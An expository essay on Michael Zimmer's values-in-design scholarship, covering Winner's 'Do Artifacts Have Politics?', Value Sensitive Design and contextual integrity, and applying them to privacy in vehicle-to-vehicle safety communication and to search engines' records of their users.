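# Michael Zimmer on Values in the Design of Information Technology

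## How technical design comes to carry values

Michael Zimmer is an American scholar of privacy and data ethics. His early work is in values in design, the study of how technical systems favour or hinder ethical and political values and how to design with those values in mind. He argues that engineers make ethical choices when they settle technical details, whether or not they notice, and that these choices should be examined while the system can still change. He developed this argument in *Surveillance, privacy and the ethics of vehicle safety communication technologies*, which covers the radio links that let cars exchange crash warnings, and in his doctoral dissertation on web search engines.

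Zimmer came to the subject through media ecology, the study of communication media as environments that shape how people think and live together. After a marketing degree at Notre Dame, he earned a master's in media ecology at New York University in 2002 and stayed for a doctorate. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum mentored him and chaired his committee. He finished his dissertation, *The Quest for the Perfect Search Engine*, in 2007, spent a year as a fellow at Yale Law School, and then taught information studies at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee from 2008 to 2019. He is now a professor in the computer science department at Marquette University and directs its Center for Data, Ethics, and Society.

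Neil Postman, who founded the media ecology programme at NYU, taught that every tool has a built-in bias that tends to make some ways of seeing and acting easier than others. He wrote as a cultural critic about whole media, such as print and television. Zimmer takes from him the premise that no medium is neutral, but one can't work out from that premise alone what to look for in a particular machine.

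The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, an essay first published in 1980, that the design or arrangement of a device can settle an issue within a community, much as a law would. People decide first whether to have the device, and then what features it should have, such as the route of a power line or the modes of access to a computer system. Zimmer's cases are mostly about the choice of features.

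Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996), in *Bias in Computer Systems*, applied the idea to software. They examined 17 computer systems from different fields and defined bias as systematic and unfair discrimination against some individuals or groups in favour of others. They also classified bias by its source. Some exists in society before the system does, some comes from technical limits, and some emerges only in use, for instance when the actual users differ from those the designers had in mind. This lets Zimmer treat a value as something an analyst can trace to a source in a given system.

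### The claim and its limits

Zimmer builds on the claim that a technical design can systematically help or hinder a value. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value broadly, as "what a person or group of people consider important in life"; Zimmer is concerned with ethical and political values such as privacy, autonomy and liberty. "Systematically" means that the effect recurs because of some feature of the design. Friedman and colleagues give the example of video systems that let office colleagues see into one another's rooms. Some systems blur the picture, which protects the privacy of the person in the room, while others show a sharp picture, which serves the group's wish to know who is in and what they are doing. These effects recur every day for everyone who uses the system.

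A design can carry values that its designer didn't intend. Winner pointed to the buses, buildings and sidewalks that kept many disabled Americans out of public life until the 1970s, and attributed them more to long neglect than to active intention. His longer example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. The machine cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but it was priced at more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs had gone by the late 1970s. Winner cited two people who had studied the controversy and concluded that the machine's developers had no wish to concentrate the industry.

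Technology is only one cause among several on this view. Winner meant his account to complement explanations based on social forces, and he rejected the idea that technology develops by its own logic and then moulds society to fit. Later writers on design methods take an interactional position. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* says that a technology's effect on users depends on the features of its design, the context of use and the people involved. The harvester, for example, arrived in a farm economy where public research had favoured large agribusiness for decades. The same machine might have done less damage if small growers had been able to buy one jointly.

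### The bridges on Long Island

Winner's best-known example doesn't fit this modest claim well, because it is about intention. Robert Moses, who built New York's parks and highways from the 1920s to the 1970s, built several parkways across Long Island. Winner reported that about two hundred overpasses there are very low, a few with only nine feet of clearance at the curb, and that Moses wanted them low to keep out twelve-foot-tall buses. Poor and Black New Yorkers mostly used public transit, so the bridges would have limited their access to Jones Beach, Moses's public park. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses.

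The sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, showed that the evidence for the story about Moses's bridges is thin. Caro's account of the motive rests on two conversations held decades after the event, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who worked for Moses, and the other with a regional planner who remembered measuring a bridge with a yardstick. The evidence for the supposed effect is even weaker. American parkways excluded trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles by rule, with a single exception that Joerges found on the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. People without cars also had other ways across the island, since a railway had been running from 1877 and ordinary roads ran beside and across the parkways. Joerges also quotes a 1951 report in which Moses blamed an 80-cent one-way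 fare for sending low-income families to Coney Island instead.

Later evidence has restored some support for the claim about Moses's motive. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the time and found Moses's substantially lower, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* reports an eastbound average of 107.6 inches, just under nine feet. All these parkways banned buses, so the ban can't explain the difference. That makes Shapiro's account more believable, though it doesn't prove it. Moses fitted each bridge to its landscape, so some of the difference could be aesthetic.

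Shapiro also explained why anyone would build a barrier when a rule already existed. Legislators can repeal a law, he said, but "You can't change a bridge after it's up" (quoted in Ein Habar's *Path Dependence*, 2023). If New York had lifted the ban, the bridges would still have stopped buses. Ein Habar cites a 2018 news report that a coach carrying teenagers crashed into a Southern State overpass.

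In the strong version of Winner's thesis, someone intends a social result and builds it into an object. If Moses had no such motive and the bridges kept nobody from the beach, that version loses the only example in Winner's essay that Joerges found immediately plausible. The weaker claim, that a design can systematically help or hinder a value, does not depend on the bridges, and the inaccessible buses, the harvester and the office cameras still support it.

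In a reply to critics, *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999), Joerges denied that he had set out to disprove Winner's account. But he does have a more general objection, which Zimmer has to answer. He holds that the power people see in built things lies in their authorization, meaning the recognised rights of some people to use them and to keep others out. Those rights change over time while the thing stays the same. In his view, the form itself constrains people only rarely, and in trivial senses. A flight of steps seems a fair counterexample, since it stops a wheelchair whatever the law permits, and this is unlikely to be trivial to the person in the wheelchair.

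The objection has more force for information systems, because so much depends on who has the right to read the records. But in software, the rule and the barrier are often the same thing. A written ban on buses is separate from a low bridge that blocks them, whereas a programmer who writes code to open a record to one party and refuse it to another creates both the rule and the barrier. Zimmer can accept that authorization matters and answer that engineers grant much of it.

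### Value-conscious design

Timing also matters, because Winner thought that people have by far the most latitude when they first introduce a technology, before equipment, investment and habit fix their choices. In *Values in Design*, Knobel and Bowker (2011) complained that most discussion of values in information technology comes too late, after the launch, when users face decisions that others have already made. They describe a community of computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and designers who try to start earlier. Nissenbaum helped bring this community together through workshops. Zimmer groups their methods under the name value-conscious design, which covers any method that makes ethical values a criterion of good design, alongside familiar criteria such as speed and reliability.

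The most developed approach is Value Sensitive Design, from Batya Friedman's group at the University of Washington. Its practitioners cycle through conceptual, technical and empirical investigations more than once. Friedman and colleagues illustrate this with a project on cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer.

A conceptual investigation begins with the people whom the system affects, including those who never use it themselves. The designers work out which values are at stake for them, how to weigh the values that conflict, and what each value means, in terms definite enough to hold a system against. For cookies the value was informed consent. Drawing partly on the ethics of research with human subjects, the team broke it into five criteria:

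- disclosure of the likely benefits and harms
- comprehension of what the site discloses
- voluntariness, so that nobody controls or coerces the choice
- competence to make it
- agreement, a clear chance to accept or decline and to withdraw later

A technical investigation focuses on the technology itself. Researchers either study how existing mechanisms support or hinder a value, or build better ones. The cookie team did both, first evaluating five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer versions, starting in 1995, against the criteria. The browsers had improved by making cookies more visible and adding options for refusing them, but in 1999 a newly installed browser still accepted every cookie without notifying the user, as in 1995. The team then modified the Mozilla browser to show each new cookie as a coloured entry in a sidebar, red for third-party cookies and green for all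 others. Clicking an entry opened a tool for managing that cookie.

Empirical investigations study people through interviews, surveys, experiments or observation. In the cookie project, the evaluations led the team to add minimal distraction as a criterion for consent. Users who face a stream of consent requests go numb or start to accept and decline by rote, so a mechanism meant to secure consent ends up preventing it. This finding about users changed the team's original definition of the value.

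Values at Play, a project of the game designer Mary Flanagan and Nissenbaum, divides designing for values into phases. The products were at first mainly computer games. In the discovery phase, the team lists the values that bear on the project, whether they come from its stated purpose, the designers or the users. In the translation phase, the team defines each value concretely, builds features that realise it, and decides what to do when two values conflict. In the verification phase, the team checks whether the product serves the values, for example by watching people use a prototype. The cookie project fits this scheme fairly well. Discovery would yield informed consent, translation would produce the five criteria and the sidebar, and verification would include the evaluations that exposed the problem of distraction.

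Zimmer's dissertation contains a conceptual investigation of the values that a search engine might support or diminish and a technical investigation of its design features, which he offers as a contribution to later attempts at a better design. He carries out no empirical investigation, so when he concludes that a system limits its users' autonomy, he relies on reasoning about the design and the norms around it rather than on observations of users.

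### Privacy as contextual integrity

A conceptual investigation needs a definition of the value in question. For privacy, Zimmer uses Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that people respect privacy when they let personal information flow according to the norms of the setting it comes from. These informational norms are rules, often unspoken, about who may pass what kind of information to whom, and on what terms. Privacy in this sense differs from secrecy, because people often tell each other private things without losing any privacy, provided the information goes where they would expect.

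Such a norm has five parts. Take a patient who tells a physician about chest pains:

- The subject is the person whom the information is about, here the patient.
- The sender is whoever passes it on. At first this is the patient too, but if the physician writes to a heart specialist, the physician becomes the sender.
- The recipient is the physician, and later the specialist.
- The type of information is medical. A physician may ask about the patient's drinking, and would seem out of line asking how the patient votes.
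- The transmission principle is the condition under which the information may pass, such as consent, confidentiality or legal compulsion. The patient speaks in confidence, and the physician may share what they hear for the sake of treatment.

A change in any one part can turn a proper flow into a violation. If the physician sends the same note to the patient's employer, only the recipient changes, but almost everyone would call it a breach of privacy. If a court orders disclosure, the transmission principle becomes legal compulsion, which many people accept within limits. The norms also don't have to be reciprocal. Patients describe their bodies to physicians, who don't describe theirs in return, and neither considers this unfair, though it would be odd between friends.

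An engineer who changes what a system records, or where it sends the record, changes one of the five parts, and can do so without anyone having decided that the norm should change. Zimmer criticizes the search industry on these grounds, arguing that its pursuit of a perfect search engine violates the contextual integrity of personal information flows.

Nissenbaum treats a breach of the norms as only a presumption against the new practice, which defenders can overturn by showing that the practice serves the values and purposes of the setting better than the old one did. Without that provision, nearly every change in how people handle information would count as wrong under the theory, including electronic medical records. Applying the theory still takes a lot of judgement, because someone has to decide which setting a new technology belongs to and what the norms of that setting were. This is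 much easier for a doctor's office than for a public road or a search box.

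## Networked cars and the privacy of drivers

The first system Zimmer examined in this way was vehicle safety communication (VSC), which was meant to prevent crashes by having cars radio their position, speed and other data to nearby cars and roadside equipment. VSC was still under development in 2005. *Values and Pragmatic Action* (2009), by Zimmer and Noëmi Manders-Huits, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, reported that seven carmakers were working on it with the US Department of Transportation and that it was forecast to reach the roads between 2010 and 2016. In his 2005 article on VSC, Zimmer argued that engineers could make driving safer without compromising drivers' privacy in public if they paid close attention to the design decisions still open.

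Each car would automatically send a message ten times a second. The message could contain the date and time, the car's location and speed, and other readings from the vehicle. It might also include a unique vehicle identification number, according to Zimmer's *Personal Information and the Design of Vehicle Safety Communication Technologies* (2005), the conference version of the article. The messages were intended for other cars and roadside units, but anyone in range with a suitable receiver could also pick them up.

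An hour's drive would produce 36,000 of these messages. Suppose someone sets up two receivers two kilometres apart on the same road, and both log the same identifier, 80 seconds apart. From the identifier and the two times alone, that person can tell which road the car took, in which direction, and that it averaged 90 km/h. More receivers would show the rest of the route, and one near where the car is parked overnight would probably reveal whose it is.

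### What changes when a car transmits

To apply contextual integrity, Zimmer first had to work out the informational norms of driving before VSC, which he did in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 3)* (2005), one of four blog posts that set out his argument. A bystander can see roughly how old the people in a car are and how they dress, but not their names or occupations. The car's make and colour are also visible, as are where it is heading and about how fast. The licence plate identifies the registered owner, but only to someone with access to the right database. Zimmer considers all of this appropriate for other people to observe.

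This information doesn't normally travel far. An observer has to be in the right place and looking, and can't examine every car that passes. They would probably lose track of a particular car in rush-hour traffic, let alone over hundreds of miles. Zimmer calls these difficulties natural barriers to mass surveillance. There are also legal barriers. The federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act stops a marketing company from getting a list of everyone who owns a minivan, for example, but a police officer with just cause may check whether a car is stolen.

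Zimmer counts the natural barriers as part of the norms, which is questionable. Nobody made a rule against strangers following a car for three hundred miles; doing so was just impractical. Counting them this way seems defensible if people accepted compulsory licence plates partly because plates revealed so little in practice. Zimmer says most people reasonably assumed that nobody was cataloguing their daily movements, but he gives no survey or other evidence for this.

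*Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 4)* (2005) then describes what happens once cars transmit data. The type of information changes, because a receiver gets an exact number, whereas an observer might misread a plate in bad light. The receiver can also get precise readings of speed, braking and steering, which an observer could only estimate.

The recipients also now include anyone who has left a receiver by the road, not just people who happen to be nearby. Digital records are also easy to copy, so Zimmer expected that insurers, marketers and government agencies might want them.

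The transmission principle is the hardest part to determine. Before VSC, drivers exposed their cars to passing glances, and the law limited what an onlooker could find out from a plate. With VSC, the car itself broadcasts constantly, and computers can search the stored records without anyone having to watch hours of camera footage. Whether drivers consent depends on whether they can switch the system off, which Zimmer lists as an open question.

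### Privacy on a public road

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 1)* (2005), Zimmer gives three reasons why theorists had neglected privacy in public, which bear on the objection that drivers on a public road have no privacy to lose. Most theorists tied privacy to a private sphere, so they found the idea of a violation in public paradoxical. Each piece of information also looks harmless by itself, so people tend to put safety or efficiency ahead of protecting it. Finally, the problem hardly came up in everyday life until storage and processing became cheap.

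Zimmer replies that whether a place is public or private doesn't determine which flows of information are appropriate there. A toll booth record shows only that a car passed at a certain time. A year of such records from many places could show where the driver works, worships and sees a doctor, even though each record describes something that happened in public.

Another version of the objection is that VSC reveals nothing more than the licence plate, which everyone can already see. Zimmer answers that a plate shows a number to someone who is there to read it, whereas a set of receivers can record every passing car over a wide area and combine the results. This seems right about a human observer, but it is weaker against automatic plate-reading cameras, since a dense network of them can do much of what the receivers do. In a city that already has such a network, VSC would make tracking cheaper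 and more precise but wouldn't introduce it. Zimmer could still say that the cameras also breach the older norms.

### The safety benefit

The case for VSC is strong. Motor vehicle crashes killed over 36,000 people a year on average in the United States, according to *Safety Benefits and Privacy Concerns of Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication*, a law journal post. Unlike a car's cameras and sensors, radio can also pick up signals around corners and in poor weather or light, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2023), a notice on vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication from the US road safety regulator. Embedded Computing Design's *Privacy in V2V communications* (2015) cites a Department of Transportation estimate that the technology would prevent 80 percent of accidents involving unimpaired drivers. That figure is best read as a ceiling, since reaching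 it would require nearly every car to have the equipment and every driver to react well.

The benefit also depends on other people taking part. If one car in ten has the radio and cars meet at random, both cars have it in only one encounter in a hundred. So a driver who switches the system off to protect their privacy also takes some protection away from everyone else. This makes an opt-out harder to defend here than for, say, website cookies.

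Preventing crashes could overcome Nissenbaum's presumption against a new practice, since arriving safely is surely one of the purposes of driving. But this justifies only the flows of information that prevent crashes. To avoid a collision, a car needs the other car's position and speed. It doesn't need the owner's identity, and the message is of no use to it a minute later. Safety is therefore a reason to broadcast to nearby cars, but not to attach a permanent identifier or archive the messages for a year.

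### How far a listener can follow a car

Encryption alone would not protect drivers' privacy, though some of the designers whom Zimmer approached thought it would. A crash warning has to reach strangers, and if every car can decrypt the messages, so can anyone who gets hold of a car's equipment. Designers have mostly left the messages readable, and *Cooperative Location Privacy in Vehicular Networks* (2020) notes that any outsider can eavesdrop on them. Even if the contents were secret, a person with two receivers could track a car by a fixed radio address on the outside of each message.

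Without authentication, a prankster could fake an emergency stop and make the cars behind brake. Each car therefore signs its messages digitally, and the receivers check the signature against a certificate. But if a car uses the same certificate for years, the certificate becomes a very reliable identifier, because nobody else can forge it.

One answer is to give each car many short-lived certificates, called pseudonyms, that don't name the owner, and have the car switch between them. If the car in the earlier example changes its identifier between the two receivers, the logs no longer match. Petit, Schaub and colleagues (2014) concluded in *Pseudonym Schemes in Vehicular Networks* that pseudonyms can meet the needs for both authentication and privacy.

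But a listener who is in range when a car changes its identifier can often link the old one to the new one. At 90 km/h a car moves 2.5 metres between messages. If one identifier vanishes and a new one appears 2.5 metres further along the same lane at the same speed, it almost certainly belongs to the same car, because there isn't room for another. Other details help a listener who misses the change. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) reports a study in which information such as vehicle size allowed tracking of up to 80 percent of vehicles despite changing pseudonyms.

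Cars are harder to track if they change pseudonyms together. In a mix-zone, such as a busy junction, all the cars take new pseudonyms while they encrypt their messages, so an outsider can't tell which new pseudonym belongs to which car. This works poorly on roads with few other cars. A car could instead stop transmitting before each change, but nearby cars would get no warnings from it while it was silent. More frequent changes also strain the systems that store and distribute certificates, as *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains.

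A different approach is the group signature, which shows that some member of a group signed a message but conceals which one. Boneh, Boyen and Shacham designed a compact version in *Short Group Signatures* (2004) and gave VSC as one of their reasons. The group would be all cars, each holding a secret pair of values, A and x, that satisfy A^(x+γ) = g, where g is public and only the key issuer knows γ. To sign a message, the car encrypts A with fresh random numbers and attaches a proof that the hidden value belongs to a valid pair. A receiver can check the proof without learning A, and two signatures from the same car look unrelated.

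The system has a group manager, who holds a separate key that can decrypt A and so identify the car. This lets the operators revoke a car's key if someone has compromised its chip, but it also means drivers are anonymous only as long as the manager chooses or a court allows.

VSC required signatures of under 250 bytes. Group signatures took 192 bytes, compared with 128 for a standard RSA signature of about the same security. Checking them took a lot of computation, and a car with fifty others in range would receive 500 a second. The designers of VSC rejected some solutions of this kind, apparently because of efficiency and cost. Group signatures wouldn't have ended tracking anyway, because each message still contains the car's position, and a listener who stays in range can follow the car.

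The remaining choices are about retention and access. A roadside unit could delete each message within seconds, or its operator could keep everything for years and let the police or insurers search it. Zimmer raised these questions without settling them, and eight years later Glancy (2013) still listed retention, interception and voluntary participation as open issues. Retention rules bind only the official operators, so drivers must rely mainly on the technical design for protection against private listeners.

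### What the United States built

The American standard, SAE J2735, defines a Basic Safety Message that a car transmits unencrypted ten times a second. The message includes the car's position, speed, acceleration, heading, steering wheel angle, brake status, and recent and predicted path. A certificate accompanies the message so receivers can authenticate it.

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) describes the system for issuing those certificates, which is designed to protect drivers' privacy from insiders as well as eavesdroppers. One body, the registration authority, takes a car's request, and another issues the certificates. Through a technique called butterfly key expansion, the system can derive any number of different keys from a single request. The registration authority can tell which keys came from the same request, so it could recognise them on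 the road and track the car. To prevent this, the issuing body alters the keys before putting them into certificates. As with the group manager, accountability requires some way to trace a pseudonym to a car, so the certificates also carry linkage values, which allow the operators to revoke all of a misbehaving car's certificates together.

In January 2017 NHTSA proposed to require the technology in all new light vehicles, using a radio system called dedicated short-range communications (DSRC). It withdrew the proposal in November 2023. In its summary, NHTSA cited the arrival of a newer radio protocol and a decision by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) about the frequencies, neither of which concerns privacy. Without a requirement, carmakers could decide whether to install the technology.

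The newer protocol is cellular vehicle-to-everything, or C-V2X. The FCC (2024) kept 30 megahertz of the band for vehicle communication and set rules for the move to C-V2X. According to ITS America's *FCC Releases Second 5.9GHZ Report and Order* (2024), this let transport agencies and companies deploy the system fully instead of relying on temporary waivers. Operators could apply for licences for C-V2X roadside units from February 2025, and the older DSRC units must shut down after December 14, 2026, under an FCC notice (2025).

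The change of radio brings back the problem of tracking, now at the radio layer. *Security Analysis of 5G NR Device-to-Device Sidelink Communications* (2025) found that radio-layer identifiers in the 5G version of C-V2X's direct link are not randomised securely and frequently, so an eavesdropper could use them to track devices. *CrossLink* (2026) found a related weakness in wireless devices generally. When a device changes one identifier but keeps another, a listener can use the unchanged one to link the old identifier to the new one. A car that changes its certificate but keeps its radio address for a few more seconds would have this weakness.

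The later design addresses Zimmer's concern about a permanent broadcast identifier fairly well, and its protections against the system's own operators go beyond his questions. It doesn't address his concern about precise data that anyone can collect, since the messages are still readable and a well-placed listener can often link them. There is no good evidence that he influenced the design. Manders-Huits and Zimmer describe his engagement with the designers as limited, and an early draft of the security standard that the carmakers' consortium promoted already included keys and network addresses that changed over time.

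Cars now also send data by a route that these protections don't cover. *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car* (2026) describes autonomous vehicles whose cameras, laser sensors and GPS feed continuous streams of data to their manufacturers. A manufacturer may well know who bought the car, so changing pseudonyms on the safety radio doesn't hide the driver from it. In 2005 Zimmer asked whether manufacturers could download personal information from a car's computer and whether service providers could sell its travel patterns to marketers, and those questions now apply even to cars without a safety radio.

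## Search engines and the records they keep of their users

Zimmer's other main case was the web search engine. Search companies sell advertising space on their results pages, usually matched to the words a person has typed. In an early short article, *The Value Implications of the Practice of Paid Search* (2006), Zimmer examined this practice in light of three values: freedom from bias, privacy and trust.

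Concern about bias was already well established. In *Shaping the Web* (2000), Introna and Nissenbaum had argued that search engines systematically give prominence to some sites at the expense of others, partly by design and partly by accident. They thought this conflicted with the ideals that had won the Web its support, and they doubted that the market would correct it. Payment is an obvious source of such bias. In *Democratizing Search?* (2009), the media scholar Bernhard Rieder describes another, which comes from ranking pages by the links that point to them. A site near the top gets more visitors, some of them link to it, and the new links push it further up.

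Zimmer's other two values concern the people who search. Introna and Nissenbaum asked which sites people would be able to find, and Zimmer also asks what the search company learns about its users. Advertising connects the two questions, because a company that charges for clicks has to record them and can earn more by predicting which advertisements a person will click.

Trust matters because users can't inspect the ranking. Search companies began putting paid links in their result lists in the 1990s, and in 2002 the US Federal Trade Commission recommended that they distinguish these from unpaid results. Clear labels address the bias from paid placement fairly well, but they do nothing about the record of searches and clicks, which users never see.

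### Perfect reach and perfect recall

In his dissertation, Zimmer turned from advertising to the industry's own ideal, the perfect search engine. Google's first press release, in 1999, said that such an engine would "process and understand all the information in the world". Larry Page, one of the company's founders, later said it would "understand exactly what you mean and give back exactly what you want". Zimmer treats the ideal as two design goals. Perfect reach means that the engine covers all information, and perfect recall means that it draws on enough knowledge of each user to return what that person wants. (Search engineers use "recall" differently, for the share of relevant documents that a system finds, which is closer to Zimmer's reach.)

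Google pursued reach by adding images, news, video, maps and scanned books to its index of websites. Some of these additions also served recall. For example, Google limited how many pages of a scanned book one person could view, and it enforced the limit by requiring readers to have an account. The company could then record which pages each reader had viewed.

The case for keeping records of users is that most queries are ambiguous. Rieder gives the example of someone who types the title of a book. If that person has spent the last hour on shopping sites, the engine can put bookshops ahead of reviews and scholarly articles. In 2008 Marissa Mayer, who ran Google's search products, compared the ideal search engine to a best friend with a photographic memory of everything you have seen.

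Zimmer extended the argument in *The Externalities of Search 2.0* (2008), whose abstract the media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan reproduced on a blog about Google. "Search 2.0" is Zimmer's name for the combination of Google's search products with services where people publish and share things about themselves. He argues that this combination necessarily requires widespread monitoring of what users do online. "Necessarily" seems too strong, because the engine in Rieder's example needs only the last hour of browsing to interpret the query and could discard that history when the session ends. More history would probably improve some results, but how much to keep is still a design choice, as it was for the roadside units that receive messages from cars.

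### How separate searches become one history

Web servers automatically log each request. For a search, the log entry typically contains the time, the query, the computer's network address and an identifier from a cookie. The network address may change, and a household may share it, but the cookie's identifier normally stays the same until someone deletes the cookie. A company can therefore sort its log by this identifier to see one browser's searches in order.

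The cookie alone covers only one browser and doesn't give the user's name. An account removes both limits, because the company can attach the browser's history to it on every computer where the person signs in. Anyone who opened a Gmail address automatically got a Google Account, and signing in to read mail also signed them in to that account. If they then searched in the same browser, Google could connect the search with their email and calendar.

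Some of Google's products also collected information about what users did on other companies' sites. Web Accelerator, a program for loading pages faster, sent all of a user's browsing through Google's servers. Web History kept a list of every site the user visited.

Most users knew little about these records until January 2006, when the press reported that Google was resisting a demand from the US Department of Justice for its search records. The dispute showed how much data the company held. In *Privacy on Planet Google* (2008), Zimmer discusses two defences that the industry and its supporters offered, one of which was that search companies collected no personal information.

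The internet company AOL showed what was wrong with this defence in August 2006, when it published over 20 million queries from 658,000 of its users. AOL had replaced the users' names with numbers, but each user kept the same number. This made the data useful to researchers, who could see how one person's searches developed, but it also meant that a single revealing query could identify the person who had made all the others. Users had made about 30 queries each on average, and people often search for their own name or address. Two *New York Times* reporters, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller, traced user 4417749 to a woman in Georgia, partly through searches that mentioned her town and other people with her surname.

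The fixed number worked like a permanent certificate in a car. If AOL had given every query a new number, identifying users this way would have been much harder, although any names in the queries would still have appeared.

### Libby and Netty

The other defence was that users already shared the same information elsewhere. A Google representative said that Web Accelerator received much of the same kind of information that people already gave their internet providers. Others said that searching for a book was no different from asking a librarian, or that scanning email to place advertisements was no different from filtering spam.

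Zimmer answers with a thought experiment about two women, Libby and Netty, who are almost identical. Both are thirty, single, gay, Hindu and of South Asian descent, and both are graduate students in Brooklyn. Both have diabetes and are thinking about having a baby. Libby gets her information from libraries, newspapers and conversation. Netty uses Google's services for nearly everything she does online. Zimmer compares them across nine settings in the dissertation, which he condenses to five in the article, and looks at how the parts of each informational norm differ. For general questions, the comparison comes out like this:

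| Part of the norm | Libby | Netty |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Various librarians and booksellers | Google |
| Type of information | Interests she may mention aloud; perhaps a shop's record of what she bought | Every query, in digital form |
| Transmission principle | She volunteers it. A code of ethics binds the librarian, but shops may use or sell their records. | Google collects it automatically. Its privacy policy lets it use the data to improve its services and disclose it to meet legal demands. |

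Of these settings, managing personal data involves the greatest change in who receives the information. Libby generally keeps her calendar to herself, and no outside company can see the files on her computer. Her stockbroker knows what she has invested, but federal law restricts what the broker may do with that information. Netty gives Google her calendar and, if she chooses, details of her investments. If she turns on a feature for searching several computers at once, Google also stores an encrypted index of her files on its servers.

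Zimmer's argument is strongest on who receives the information. A bookseller may guess Libby's politics from what she buys, and a librarian may know her religion, but neither knows both. If Netty searched for insulin doses, fertility clinics and a Hindu temple in the same week, her search engine would receive all three searches. Together they would show far more than any one of them, as with a year of toll booth records. So the two women's situations differ, even if Libby also gives each piece of information to someone.

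This answers the librarian comparison well. It also helps with the spam filter comparison, because an advertising system, unlike a spam filter, serves a third party as well as the person receiving the mail. It works less well for internet providers, because a provider can also see much of a single customer's activity. There Zimmer has to rely on Google being an additional recipient, with its own terms and uses for the data.

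Zimmer's account of the transmission principle is less convincing. He says that Libby volunteers information, while Netty is "compelled" to let Google collect it as a condition of using the service. But Netty could use another search engine, and a shop may also require some information before selling Libby a book. A more defensible contrast is that Libby can decide what to say each time, whereas Netty can't search Google without adding to a record.

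The experiment is an argument from invented cases and includes no measurements. Zimmer lists what Google's products could capture and quotes a policy under which the company "may combine" information from different services, but he doesn't establish how much Google combined or how many people lived like Netty. He also chose two extremes. A real Libby would probably have paid by card and used a library whose computers recorded her loans, and Zimmer points out that the authorities might subpoena such records. The cases show that "already shared" is a poor test of privacy, but not how large the difference was for an ordinary user in 2008.

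### Why the old norms deserve protection

Even if Zimmer is right that Google changed the norms, the change was not necessarily bad. Contextual integrity favours existing norms, and some existing norms are poor. In a village library where the borrowing register lies open on the desk and everyone reads it, a librarian who closed the register would change an established flow of information, and most people would call that an improvement. Nissenbaum allows for such cases by asking whether the new practice serves the setting better, but answering that requires a view of what the setting is for.

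Zimmer uses the term "spheres of mobility" for the physical, intellectual and digital spaces in which people have been able to move and explore without answering to anyone. Roads are one such space, libraries are another, and the internet is the newest. He connects this freedom to open inquiry, liberty and personal autonomy, which he describes as fundamental to American culture. He argues that people can work out for themselves what to think and who to be only if they have some room to explore without oversight, and that the old norms deserve protection because they kept that room open.

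He supports this with a pattern from earlier technologies, including the vehicle tracking discussed above. Computers helped libraries manage their collections, but they also recorded each patron's borrowing in a database. Publishers developed digital rights management, software that controls the use of copyrighted works, partly so that more works could circulate online, but it also became a way to monitor what people read and watched. In each case, a tool that helped people travel or get information also recorded what they did. Zimmer calls this a Faustian bargain, a phrase he takes from Postman.

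People weren't always free from oversight in these spaces, even before search engines. Libraries kept records of loans long before Google, and in 1987 the *New York Times* reported that the FBI had asked New York librarians to help it find spies. Still, librarians' codes of confidentiality suggest that many thought people should be free from such oversight.

Search engines have also enlarged the freedom that Zimmer wants to protect. Libby may have to ask an embarrassing question of a librarian who knows her, whereas Netty can type it in alone. Although Netty reveals more to a company, she reveals less to people she knows, so someone who fears gossip more than a subpoena could reasonably prefer her position.

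Much also depends on whether these records discourage people from exploring. Zimmer cites press reports that searchers had grown anxious after the events of 2006, but also says that people kept taking up Google's services. Both could be true if people went on searching but avoided certain subjects. To show this, Zimmer would need evidence about what they stopped looking for, which he does not offer.

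### Users who accept the trade

Some users knowingly accept the bargain. One told the *New York Times* in 2006 that he wasn't sure he wanted all his personal information on a server in Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters. But he said the service was such an improvement that "I can't help it". Consent is also a transmission principle, so if people like him agree, Google has perhaps not wronged them.

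Whether users do agree depends on what counts as consent. The cookie project's criteria, described earlier, included disclosure, comprehension and a chance to withdraw. A person who signs up for email, and later for a calendar, agrees to each service separately and may never consider what someone could learn from the combined record. One person's consent also doesn't cover others. If Libby writes to Netty's Gmail address, Google receives the email whether or not Libby has agreed to anything.

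Some users understand all this and still want the service. Zimmer's argument is weakest in their case, because autonomy is one of the values he appeals to, and they exercise it when they choose a convenient service. He could reply that free inquiry benefits everyone, so society loses something when most people give up unrecorded reading, even if each does so willingly. That would be an argument for limits on the whole industry, and it needs more support than one user's story.

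Google has since made part of the trade more explicit. In May 2025 it announced that AI Mode, the part of its search engine that writes answers to questions, would tailor suggestions to a user's past searches and let users connect other Google services, starting with Gmail. In January 2026 it launched Personal Intelligence, which connected Gmail and Google Photos and was at first available to paying subscribers in the United States who switched it on. Someone planning a trip could then get suggestions that took account of a hotel booking in their email. This is very close to perfect recall as Zimmer described it, and the personal material now shapes the answer itself as well as the order of the links. The opt-in is an improvement on automatic collection, but it controls only whether Google uses the email in a search, not whether Google holds it.

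### Naming values and choosing a design

Rieder argues that critics of search engines rely on certain values without basing them on a larger account of what a good society requires, and that their recommendations are vague. He attributes the vagueness partly to a lack of technical knowledge in the humanities and partly to the absence of such an account, since it's hard to say how search should work without a clear standpoint. He writes about search criticism in general and doesn't discuss Zimmer. He sets privacy aside because he considers it an issue for every system that stores personal data.

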